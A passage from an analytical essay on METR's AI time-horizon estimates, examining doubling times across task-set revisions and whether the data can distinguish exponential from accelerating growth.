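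Two more models came out within five days of each other in November 2025. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for o3. The doubling time since o3 is about eight months if measured to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about four and a half months if measured to Claude Opus 4.5, so an estimate based only on the latest model could have changed substantially within a week.

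### The January 2026 estimates

METR designed TH1.1 to measure strong models more precisely. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out models that were no longer available, that needed large changes to their scaffolds, or that had been far from the frontier. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But the estimate for models from 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. For models from 2024 onward it fell from 109 days to 89, but METR gave no interval for that figure. The fit to the whole period was slightly less linear than before.

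These changes came from remeasuring the same years with different tasks, so they don't mean progress sped up between the two estimates. The older models scored lower on the new tasks and the newer ones higher, which made the line between them steeper. The table gives METR's estimates for the main models, with 95% intervals where it published them for TH1.1.

| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
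| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not retested |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | not retested |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | not retested |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 5 minutes (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |
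| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not tested | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | not tested | above 16 hours |

Among the recent models, GPT-5 changed the most. Its estimated horizon had disappointed some people in August, but by January it had risen by 55%, to more than three and a half hours. The added long tasks also narrowed the uncertainty intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

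### Claude Opus 4.6 and the top of the scale

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then soon corrected this to 12. METR's curve-fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Most of METR's tasks were well within Opus 4.6's ability, so a shallower curve through those results fell to 50% success at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

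The corrected figure was still very uncertain. Its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra reports that the data included 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. This left METR with little data for estimating the upper end of the curve.

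In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) examined how much they affect its results. It changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve can stay high for short tasks and then fall steeply, crossing 50% at a shorter task length. Across the reasonable kinds of curve that METR tried, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

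The choice of tasks made a larger difference. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR used only the private ones, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the horizon changed by 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from removing the public RE-Bench tasks, on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. It succeeded in every run of one of them, a chatbot training task that Opus 4.5 had failed every time.

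Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the high scores seemed legitimate to METR. Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization problems, such as the RE-Bench tasks. METR suspected that the result mostly showed how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

The latest models show either a striking acceleration or a slowdown from the pace since 2024, depending on whether METR counts the public tasks. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of around five hours after the correction. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, the horizon was doubling about every two months. If it reached a little over seven, the doubling time was almost five months.

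On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was too long for the task set to measure well, and posted its notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. No task in TH1.1 took people more than 30 hours, so models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours could get very similar results. This imprecision could hide an upward bend on a logarithmic chart or create a false one, depending on how models did on the few longest tasks.

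### Models without a measured horizon

METR added no models to its chart in the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were among those without a published horizon. METR warns that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because METR lacks the capacity to test every model and a measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks. A frontier model can therefore be missing from the chart or appear long after its release.

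For Anthropic's strongest models, METR used other evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no previously tested public model had solved. METR concluded that the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this.

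That is useful evidence against a very large jump, but the judgment is imprecise. Without an upper limit on the horizon, METR could not have distinguished a model exactly on trend from one a doubling or more above it. METR also thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

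By September, METR depended even more on what Anthropic told it. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, including a budget version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Later in September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", largely because of a strong result on the same test, along with more information from Anthropic. It published this assessment only in November. Anthropic could review and edit the text of both assessments before METR approved them.

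None of these assessments gives a number of hours, so they can't be added to the trend line. A stall in 2026 is still unlikely, because METR kept finding that new models were better than the old ones.

### The November 2026 estimate

TH2 extended the scale to tasks that would take a person about 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. Using TH2 and TH1.1 together, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Horizons grow about tenfold a year at the central estimate, about 50-fold if the doubling time is 2.1 months, and between five- and sixfold if it is 4.9 months.

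The estimate covers tasks whose results a program can check. According to the MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America summarizes, progress on these tasks was still exponential, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

A naive extrapolation reaches the 200-hour tasks in July 2027. Working backward from that date at 3.6 months per doubling puts the trend line at about 45 hours in late November 2026. From the same starting point, the ends of the interval for the doubling time give April and October 2027. The central estimate implies a one-month horizon in about June 2027. That is two years earlier than Kwa and colleagues projected from the long-run trend, but in line with their forecast from the 2024–2025 models.

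The implications of a horizon this long are less clear. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully debug one failing test together, but that teams routinely split up month-long projects. Many longer projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size by dividing them up and keeping good records.

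Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But if it worked even partly, horizons could start to rise much faster once they passed a few weeks, even without any speed-up in AI research. Part of that rise might come only from counting many shorter tasks as one long task.

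The next table sets out the estimates of the doubling time.

| Source | Results used | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | TH1, models from 2019 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues | TH1, 2024 models | 143 days | 5.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | TH1, 2025 models to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1, models from 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
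| METR, January 2026 | TH1, models from 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1, models from 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1 with three older TH1 estimates, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1, models from 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1, models from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | TH1.1 and TH2 together | 3.6 months (2.1–4.9), or about 110 days | 10-fold |

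### One line, one break or a curve

A single line with a seven-month doubling time no longer fits well. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in the original paper, it would reach only about 13 hours by late November 2026, and even that is generous because o3 was already above the line. Opus 4.6 came close to 13 hours nine months before that date, and Mythos Preview passed it in the spring. The November interval for the doubling time also excludes seven months.

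A break around 2024 fits better. The estimates that start in 2024 are 109 and 89 days, and the November estimate is about 110, so the pace since the break could well have been constant. The research group Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. But the date of the break is uncertain, because progress was very uneven. The TH1.1 estimates give these average doubling times between selected models:

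| Models | Period | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 27 months |
| GPT-4o to o3 | May 2024 to April 2025 | 5 to 121 minutes | 2.4 months |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2025 to February 2026 | 2 to 12 hours | 3.8 months |

Each row depends on only two models, and the first row is especially imprecise because the estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o each lie within the other's interval. Still, growth was fastest in the middle, possibly because this stretch was unusually easy. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a small improvement can take a model through that range quickly. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

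This could explain part of the apparent break, and it would make the 89-day doubling time since 2024 too short for predicting future growth. It can't explain the whole break, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 were both beyond the easy range and the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months between them. However, that figure depends heavily on the starting model. Starting with o3, which came out seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives 5.2 months.

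If growth is still superexponential, doublings in 2026 should have taken less time than those in 2025. The published estimates show no clear sign of this, since the November figure is longer than the 89 days METR found in January. But the two used different tasks, and the November interval is also consistent with doubling times that shrink considerably. Suppose a doubling took four months in early 2025, when the horizon was one hour, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. By the time the horizon reached 45 hours, a doubling would take about 2.2 months, just inside the interval. With reductions of 5%, it would take three months, close to the central estimate.

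Even that comparison is too strict a test of the steeper curve, because a fitted doubling time averages the pace over several years rather than giving the pace at the end. METR still fits an exponential, partly because an exponential described the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But those data end before most of the growth now in dispute.

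## Whether the data can tell a curve from a straight line

A statistician can tell whether the trend on METR's logarithmic chart is straight or bends upward only if the models are spread over enough time for a bend to show and the errors are small compared with it. It also helps to choose the test before seeing the data. Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models from a little over six years, seven of them from 2024 and 2025. Their error bars have typically run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, but if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon after a year would be only 1.3 times as long as under steady doubling.

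In a note on the limits of METR's method, Thomas Kwa (METR, 2026) warned against taking individual horizons too literally. He could not say whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little sense in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Errors that the models share

METR calculates its intervals with the bootstrap described earlier, which repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and runs, and refits the success curve each time. It draws with replacement, so a sample can include some families more than once and omit others. Drawing whole families first rightly widens the interval, because similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

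The errors in different models' horizons tend to go the same way, because all the models attempt the same tasks and tend to succeed on the same ones. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the results of different models. METR bootstraps each model separately, so these intervals can't show how the errors are correlated.

An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the trend's slope or curvature. But an error that affects only tasks of a certain length raises or lowers the measured horizons of models near that length, which can make steady growth look curved. An estimate of the slope can therefore be fairly reliable even if the estimate of the curvature is not.

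Running the models more often on the same tasks would not make the horizon estimates much more precise. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and task length alone set the chance of success, an AI would get the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happened 83% of the time. Eight runs on one task therefore provide far less information than eight independent observations, and greater precision would require more tasks.

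The bootstrap also takes the list of models as given, although another year's releases might have scattered differently around the same trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, measures this variation between models. For frontier models since 2023, it estimates a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. METR got an interval of almost the same width, 107 to 161 days, by resampling tasks. Each interval leaves out the uncertainty that the other measures. If the two uncertainties are independent, the combined interval is about 97 to 174 days, which still assumes that the doubling time was constant.

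### What the 2025 comparison ruled out

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025: a straight line on an ordinary scale, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted very well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon ($R^2 \geq 0.96$). The other two fitted poorly, which is why METR still fits an exponential.

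The table gives a rough calculation of how much the comparison can rule out. Each curve passes exactly through GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes, and the table lists its values on the release dates of two models in between.

| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on an ordinary scale | 55 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Exponential | 1.9 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
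| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 63 seconds | 4.0 minutes |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 35 seconds | 2.1 minutes |
| Simple hyperbola | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| METR's estimate (TH1) | 36 seconds | 5.4 minutes |

The ordinary straight line and the hyperbola are off by factors of 9 to 92. Of the other three curves, the one that accelerates most fits GPT-3.5 best, while GPT-4 falls between the exponential and the mildest accelerating curve. METR's interval for GPT-4, 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, includes both curves' values.

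The hyperbola was also an extreme version of superexponential growth. In its simplest form, the horizon doubles whenever the time left until the final date halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A poor fit to that curve is no evidence against growth in which each doubling takes 5% or 10% less time than the previous one.

The high $R^2$ doesn't rule out a curve either. If each doubling from GPT-2 to o3 had taken 10% less time than the last, and METR had measured every horizon without error, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those horizons would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.98. A straight-line fit will have a high $R^2$ for almost any curve that rises smoothly through 12 doublings.

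Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves but decided against them. A double exponential, for example, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit worse, and with only 12 AI models in the data, the extra parameters would probably have fitted noise. They also pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so they could not predict a plateau from data that did not yet show one. Choosing the simple exponential was sensible for a forecast in early 2025, but that choice is a poor reason to assume exponential growth now, because the longest horizon in their comparison was under two hours and METR has since measured one above 16 hours.

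### Early models and the choice of start date

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are the only models on the chart from before 2023, so three points cover the first four years. Because they are far from the other points, they strongly affect the fitted line. They are also the least comparable with the others, because METR measured them mainly on its very short tasks and never retested them on TH1.1. Some of those short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can get right a quarter of the time by guessing. METR's curve does not account for this, but Kwa and colleagues found that it made no meaningful difference to their results.

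In METR's note, Kwa argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope of the long-run trend is similar either way. That is fair for the slope, but the choice does affect whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. On METR's TH1 estimates, horizons doubled every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and o3. If GPT-2's horizon was three seconds, they had doubled every 7.3 months before GPT-4, so growth sped up. If it was half a second, they had doubled every 5.2 months, so growth slowed down.

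Leaving out the early models avoids this problem but requires choosing where the line starts. In METR's exploratory work with only 2023 and 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three. They concluded that this record was too short for a robust extrapolation, so they wrote the very short tasks to extend it to earlier models.

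Over a short period, steady exponential growth can easily look as if it is speeding up. The time horizons of six leading models that METR measured on TH1.1 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) scatter around the trend line fitted to them by about 0.4 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.3. Suppose the true doubling time is 207 days and seven models, spread evenly over 14 months, scatter by the same amount. A line fitted to those seven would show a doubling time of 170 days or less about one time in six, and 144 days or less about one time in 40.

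METR's estimate for the 2024 models was 143 days. This would be fairly strong evidence of faster growth if someone had decided in 2023 to test the 2024 models. But 2024 seems to have attracted attention because its models did well. A researcher who picks whichever of several start dates makes later growth look fastest will find a result this extreme much more often than one time in 40.

The start date affects the estimated bend even more. A parabola fitted to the logarithms of those six horizons bends downward, with the bend just under two standard errors from zero, which would suggest that growth has been slowing since GPT-4o. Without GPT-4o, the bend nearly disappears and its standard error is about five times as large.

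Later models are a fairer test of the speed-up, since nobody could choose the start date to suit them. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to frontier models released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, and compared it with the eight frontier models that METR measured afterward. All eight were above the line, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times what the line predicted. That all eight were above it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because this would happen even if the earlier line were only a little too shallow. But a gap of nearly two doublings is large and hard to reconcile with steady growth at the earlier rate. Either a break in the trend or a smooth curve would explain it.

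### A break or a smooth bend

A straight line has two parameters, the simplest superexponential curve has three, and a line with one break has four, counting the date of the break. Because of its extra parameters, the broken line will nearly always fit best, so a fair test has to allow for them. Kwa and colleagues recommended change-point analysis, which tests every possible date for a break and then estimates how often the same search would find an equally good break in data that had none.

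That could show whether one steady exponential is enough. Telling a sudden break from a smooth bend is much harder. Suppose the doubling time fell abruptly from seven months to four, halfway through a four-year record. The parabola that best fits this broken line is never more than a quarter of a doubling away from it, and typically only a tenth. If models scatter around the trend by 0.4 of a doubling, separating the two shapes by two standard errors would take about 75 frontier models over those four years. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AIs, not all of them at the frontier.

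If both shapes are extended past the end of the record, the parabola gives a horizon twice as long as the broken line does after one year, and nearly six times as long after two. Future models may therefore provide the best evidence on past growth.

Moss (2026) makes the most direct comparison of shapes on recent data, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss used an item response model, which estimates each task's difficulty and each AI's ability together, and tried four shapes for how ability changes with release date. These were a straight line, which gives exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve, which levels off.

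All four fitted the TH1.1 results through GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The quadratic reached a one-month horizon ten months before the straight line did, and a 125-year horizon in December 2029, compared with July 2032 for the straight line. The S-curve almost never reached either horizon. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

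The results slightly favored acceleration, since the power law could have come out slower than exponential but came out faster. This is weak evidence, because the S-curve fitted as well as the other curves. Moss's intervals also understate the uncertainty, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

In the comments below the post, a METR researcher guessed that the best fits over the whole record since 2019 would be an exponential or a slightly faster power law. Moss then repeated the analysis with the older AI models included. The four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the older models added a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed closely. A line with a break might have followed it, but Moss did not try one on the full data because the statistical models took so long to run.

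### A nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

All the analyses so far assume that doubling a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether the task takes two minutes or two hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Their first model is

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI number $j$ succeeds on a task of length $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is the AI's ability. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. All the AIs share the same $f$ and the same slope $\beta$.

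Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks need not be equally hard. Tasks in the same family share part of that difficulty. The model allows for similar results across repeated runs on a task, so an AI's eighth run on a task counts for less than its first run on a new one.

To check that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, some based on overall success rates and others on the 50% or 80% horizons. Both new models beat a simpler version of METR's method, with one slope for all AIs, on all 12 scores. That simpler version had beaten METR's original method on 11 of them. Most of the new models' gain came from six AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the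 new horizons for these AIs were outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed on the strongest AIs.

The gain comes from the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes described earlier, where $f$ is almost flat. Elsewhere, $f$ is close to straight.

In principle, this could make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose ability rises at a constant rate and the horizon normally doubles every six months, but going from 2 to 30 minutes takes only as much improvement as one normal doubling. That stretch contains 3.9 doublings, so the doubling time falls to about a month and a half while the horizon crosses it, then returns to six months. A trend measured from 3 minutes to 5 hours would have an average doubling time of 3.8 months, even though ability never sped up.

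But the flat stretch does not seem to have caused most of METR's measured speed-up. If it had, the speed-up should have largely disappeared when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ against release date, but it remained. Once rescaled, the abilities almost coincided with METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$) and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were.

This is probably because METR's method uses an AI's results on every task to calculate its horizon, which limits the effect of one flat stretch. METR's horizons therefore work well as a general ability score expressed in minutes, even where they are poor estimates of the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. The flat stretch would distort the trend more on a chart that used better estimates of that length.

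The same thing could happen at greater lengths. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should stay on the straight part of the curve. TH2 extends to about 200 hours, beyond the 30 hours their analysis covers. If difficulty hardly rises between, say, 40 and 200 hours, horizons will pass through that range quickly and growth will look superexponential. If it rises steeply, growth will appear to stall. Refitting $f$ with enough long tasks would reveal either problem, but checking METR's usual straight-line model would not.

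### A mistake that raised the latest points

A small technical error can also change the shape, if it affects new models more than old ones. One example is the penalty on steep success curves that inflated METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The program should have chosen the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that made the observed results most likely. Until March 3, 2026, it instead maximized

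$$C \cdot (\text{log-likelihood}) - \beta^2$$

with $C$ set to 10. The last term is a form of regularization, a penalty that statisticians use to keep a fit from following noise too closely.

METR explains that the shallower curves lengthened the horizons of strong models such as Opus 4.6 but tended to shorten those of weak models, which fail most of the tasks. This made growth look too fast. METR corrected this by raising $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

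For the recent models that changed most, the 20% correction was about a third of a doubling. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a year of growth would exceed steady growth by only slightly more than that. Before March 2026, an upward bend seen in the last few points could therefore have come partly from the program.

Other choices shift the results in the same direction. Most of the alternative success curves that METR tried gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, by up to 35%. Estimates for older models changed less, because the task set has plenty of tasks both longer and shorter than their horizons. The version with a single slope for all models best predicted results on held-out task families, and Nguyen and Fithian later used it for comparison. It also gave Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon than METR's standard method did. If METR adopted one of these alternatives, the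 most recent points on the chart would be lower and any recent acceleration would look weaker.

### How much more data it would take

The table gives a rough estimate of how long a record would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting the bend at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that METR measures seven frontier models a year, about the rate in Malo and colleagues' data, that the models scatter around the true curve by 0.4 of a doubling, and that the doubling time is four months in the middle of the record.

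| Each doubling takes | Years of data | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 2.0 | 14 |
| 10% less time | 2.7 | 19 |
| 5% less time | 3.6 | 25 |

A longer record would help far more than one with more models in the same period. If models keep arriving at the same rate, doubling the record's length would make the estimate of the curvature more than five times as precise, while doubling the number of models in the same period would make it only 1.4 times as precise. Halving the scatter, perhaps by using a much larger task set, would shorten the wait to tell a curve from a straight line by about a quarter.

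By this calculation, a complete record starting in January 2024 could have shown a 10% shortening by the autumn of 2026. The actual record has gaps where it matters most. METR added no horizons to its chart in the summer of 2026, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was above 16 hours. New measurements on TH2 can fill the gap only if its long tasks are on the same scale as the older ones. The calculation also leaves out errors that vary with task length and does not distinguish a smooth bend from a break.

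Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, approached the problem from theory. In their model, improvements of a fixed size arrive at random moments, and an ideal observer sees every one of them. The observer has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a constant rate or at one that rises by the same percentage each time. For a small increase, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

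$$n \approx \left(12 z^2\right)^{1/3} \ell^{-2/3}$$

where $\ell$ is the increase in the logarithm of the rate from one improvement to the next, and $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement is one doubling of the horizon and each takes 10% less time than the last, $\ell$ is 0.105 and the observer needs about 14 doublings. With 5% less time, it takes about 23.

Horizons doubled about 14 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so an ideal observer might only now be able to tell a curve from a straight line. But the formula applies to an observer who already knows the initial pace. One who had to estimate it from the same data would need about 60% more doublings, or roughly 23.

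The answer also depends on the size of each improvement. If progress comes in steps of 10% instead of whole doublings, the ideal observer needs about 54 steps, which add up to only seven or eight doublings. This is because random variation in timing averages out better over many small steps than over a few large ones. Li and colleagues do not offer their numbers as forecasts of AI development. Real observers see only the models that companies release, some time after the improvements behind them.

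The wait for better data is a serious problem for some forecasts. The AI Futures Project's timelines model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling gets. METR points out that there is little data on this parameter, and that changing it can move the model's predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

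## How the choice of tasks and the human timings affect the trend

Some flaws in METR's tasks and timings change every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Other flaws cause errors that grow with task length. Newer models have longer horizons, so these errors affect them more and can make steady growth look as if it is speeding up or slowing down.

Suppose METR records a task of true length $t$ as

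$$t' = c\,t^{1+a}$$

A horizon is a task length, so it changes in the same way:

$$\log h' = \log c + (1+a)\log h$$

The constant $c$ shifts the trend line, and the exponent $a$ changes its slope, dividing the measured doubling time by $1+a$. The line stays straight in both cases. It would curve only if the error grew faster at some task lengths than at others.

Thomas Kwa gives examples of both kinds of error in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). Averaging the human times with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%. This would affect $c$ and be equivalent to about six weeks of progress at four months per doubling. Kwa also argues that an error growing steadily with task length would hardly affect the doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR timed the shortest tasks correctly but gradually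 overestimated longer ones, up to a factor of two for the longest, a measured doubling time of 7 months would really be about 7.6 months.

The same twofold error matters far more if it affects only long tasks. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from two hours to 12, with a doubling time of 3.8 months. If METR's task lengths are right at two hours but double the true length at 12 hours, Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours and the doubling time was 6.2 months. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, raised this concern. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

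### New tasks and a steeper trend

The January 2026 revision shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. METR's estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. These models came out 21 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 5.2 months between them on the old tasks and every 3.6 months on the new ones.

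METR had also switched the program it used to run the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR tested three of the models with both programs on both sets of tasks, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The last row gives the average doubling time between GPT-4o and o3.

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
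|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |
| Doubling time | 3.3 months | 3.0 months | 2.6 months | 2.4 months |

The new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth with either program. Switching to Inspect changed it less, though the switch lowered GPT-4o's result on the old tasks by a third.

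METR removed or rewrote tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat, and added HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks. It also revised the human times of 26 tasks. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

For models since 2023, the new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set, 53 of them in revised form. Replacing only some of the tasks moved the estimate almost to the edge of the range for replacing all of them.

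### The shortage of long tasks

For most of 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, but only 14 tasks in METR's original set fell in that range. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, argues that people were drawing far too many conclusions from those 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. But it failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes.

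Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests. The essay's author suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model on them because attackers could use the same skills. If so, a company could sharply raise its next model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity, even if the model got no better at long tasks in general. The company wouldn't need to see METR's private tasks, because METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks.

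A few tasks can matter this much because small differences in score mean large differences in horizon. A reader of the essay pointed out that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had overall scores of about 66%, 70% and 75%. METR's original horizons for them were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so the horizon doubled with each gain of five or six percentage points. At that rate, solving one more of the 170 tasks would lengthen the horizon by 7% or 8%, and by more if the task came from a small family, because those tasks get more weight.

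The essay's author also suspected that METR's method produces a straight line almost automatically. The author could recover the same exponential trend from only each model's overall score, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7. A METR employee replied that many other success curves also give an exponential. The employee thought this happens because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another reader estimated success only from tasks of similar length, without fitting a curve, and found a similar overall trend with somewhat wider intervals.

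These replies are convincing on the narrow point that METR's choice of curve did not force scores to rise steadily, since scores could have stalled or jumped. But a gain of nine percentage points in seven months sounds much less impressive than a threefold increase in the horizon, and only the human times justify converting one into the other. The case for exponential growth therefore depends on those times being about right across the whole range of tasks.

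METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies task selection as the largest source of uncertainty. TH1.1 has more long tasks, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even that set as nearly saturated by February.

A shortage of long tasks mostly adds noise. It would bias the trend in one direction only if the few long tasks were also unusually easy or hard for AI, compared with other work of the same length. They may be unusually easy, because METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage within a year or two. Even though METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and AI, someone looking for a 20-hour task that models might soon manage may pick one that suits AI better than most 20-hour projects do. The very short tasks did not go through the same selection. If the long tasks suit AI better, METR would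 overestimate newer models' horizons, and growth would look faster than it is.

### How long the tasks really take people

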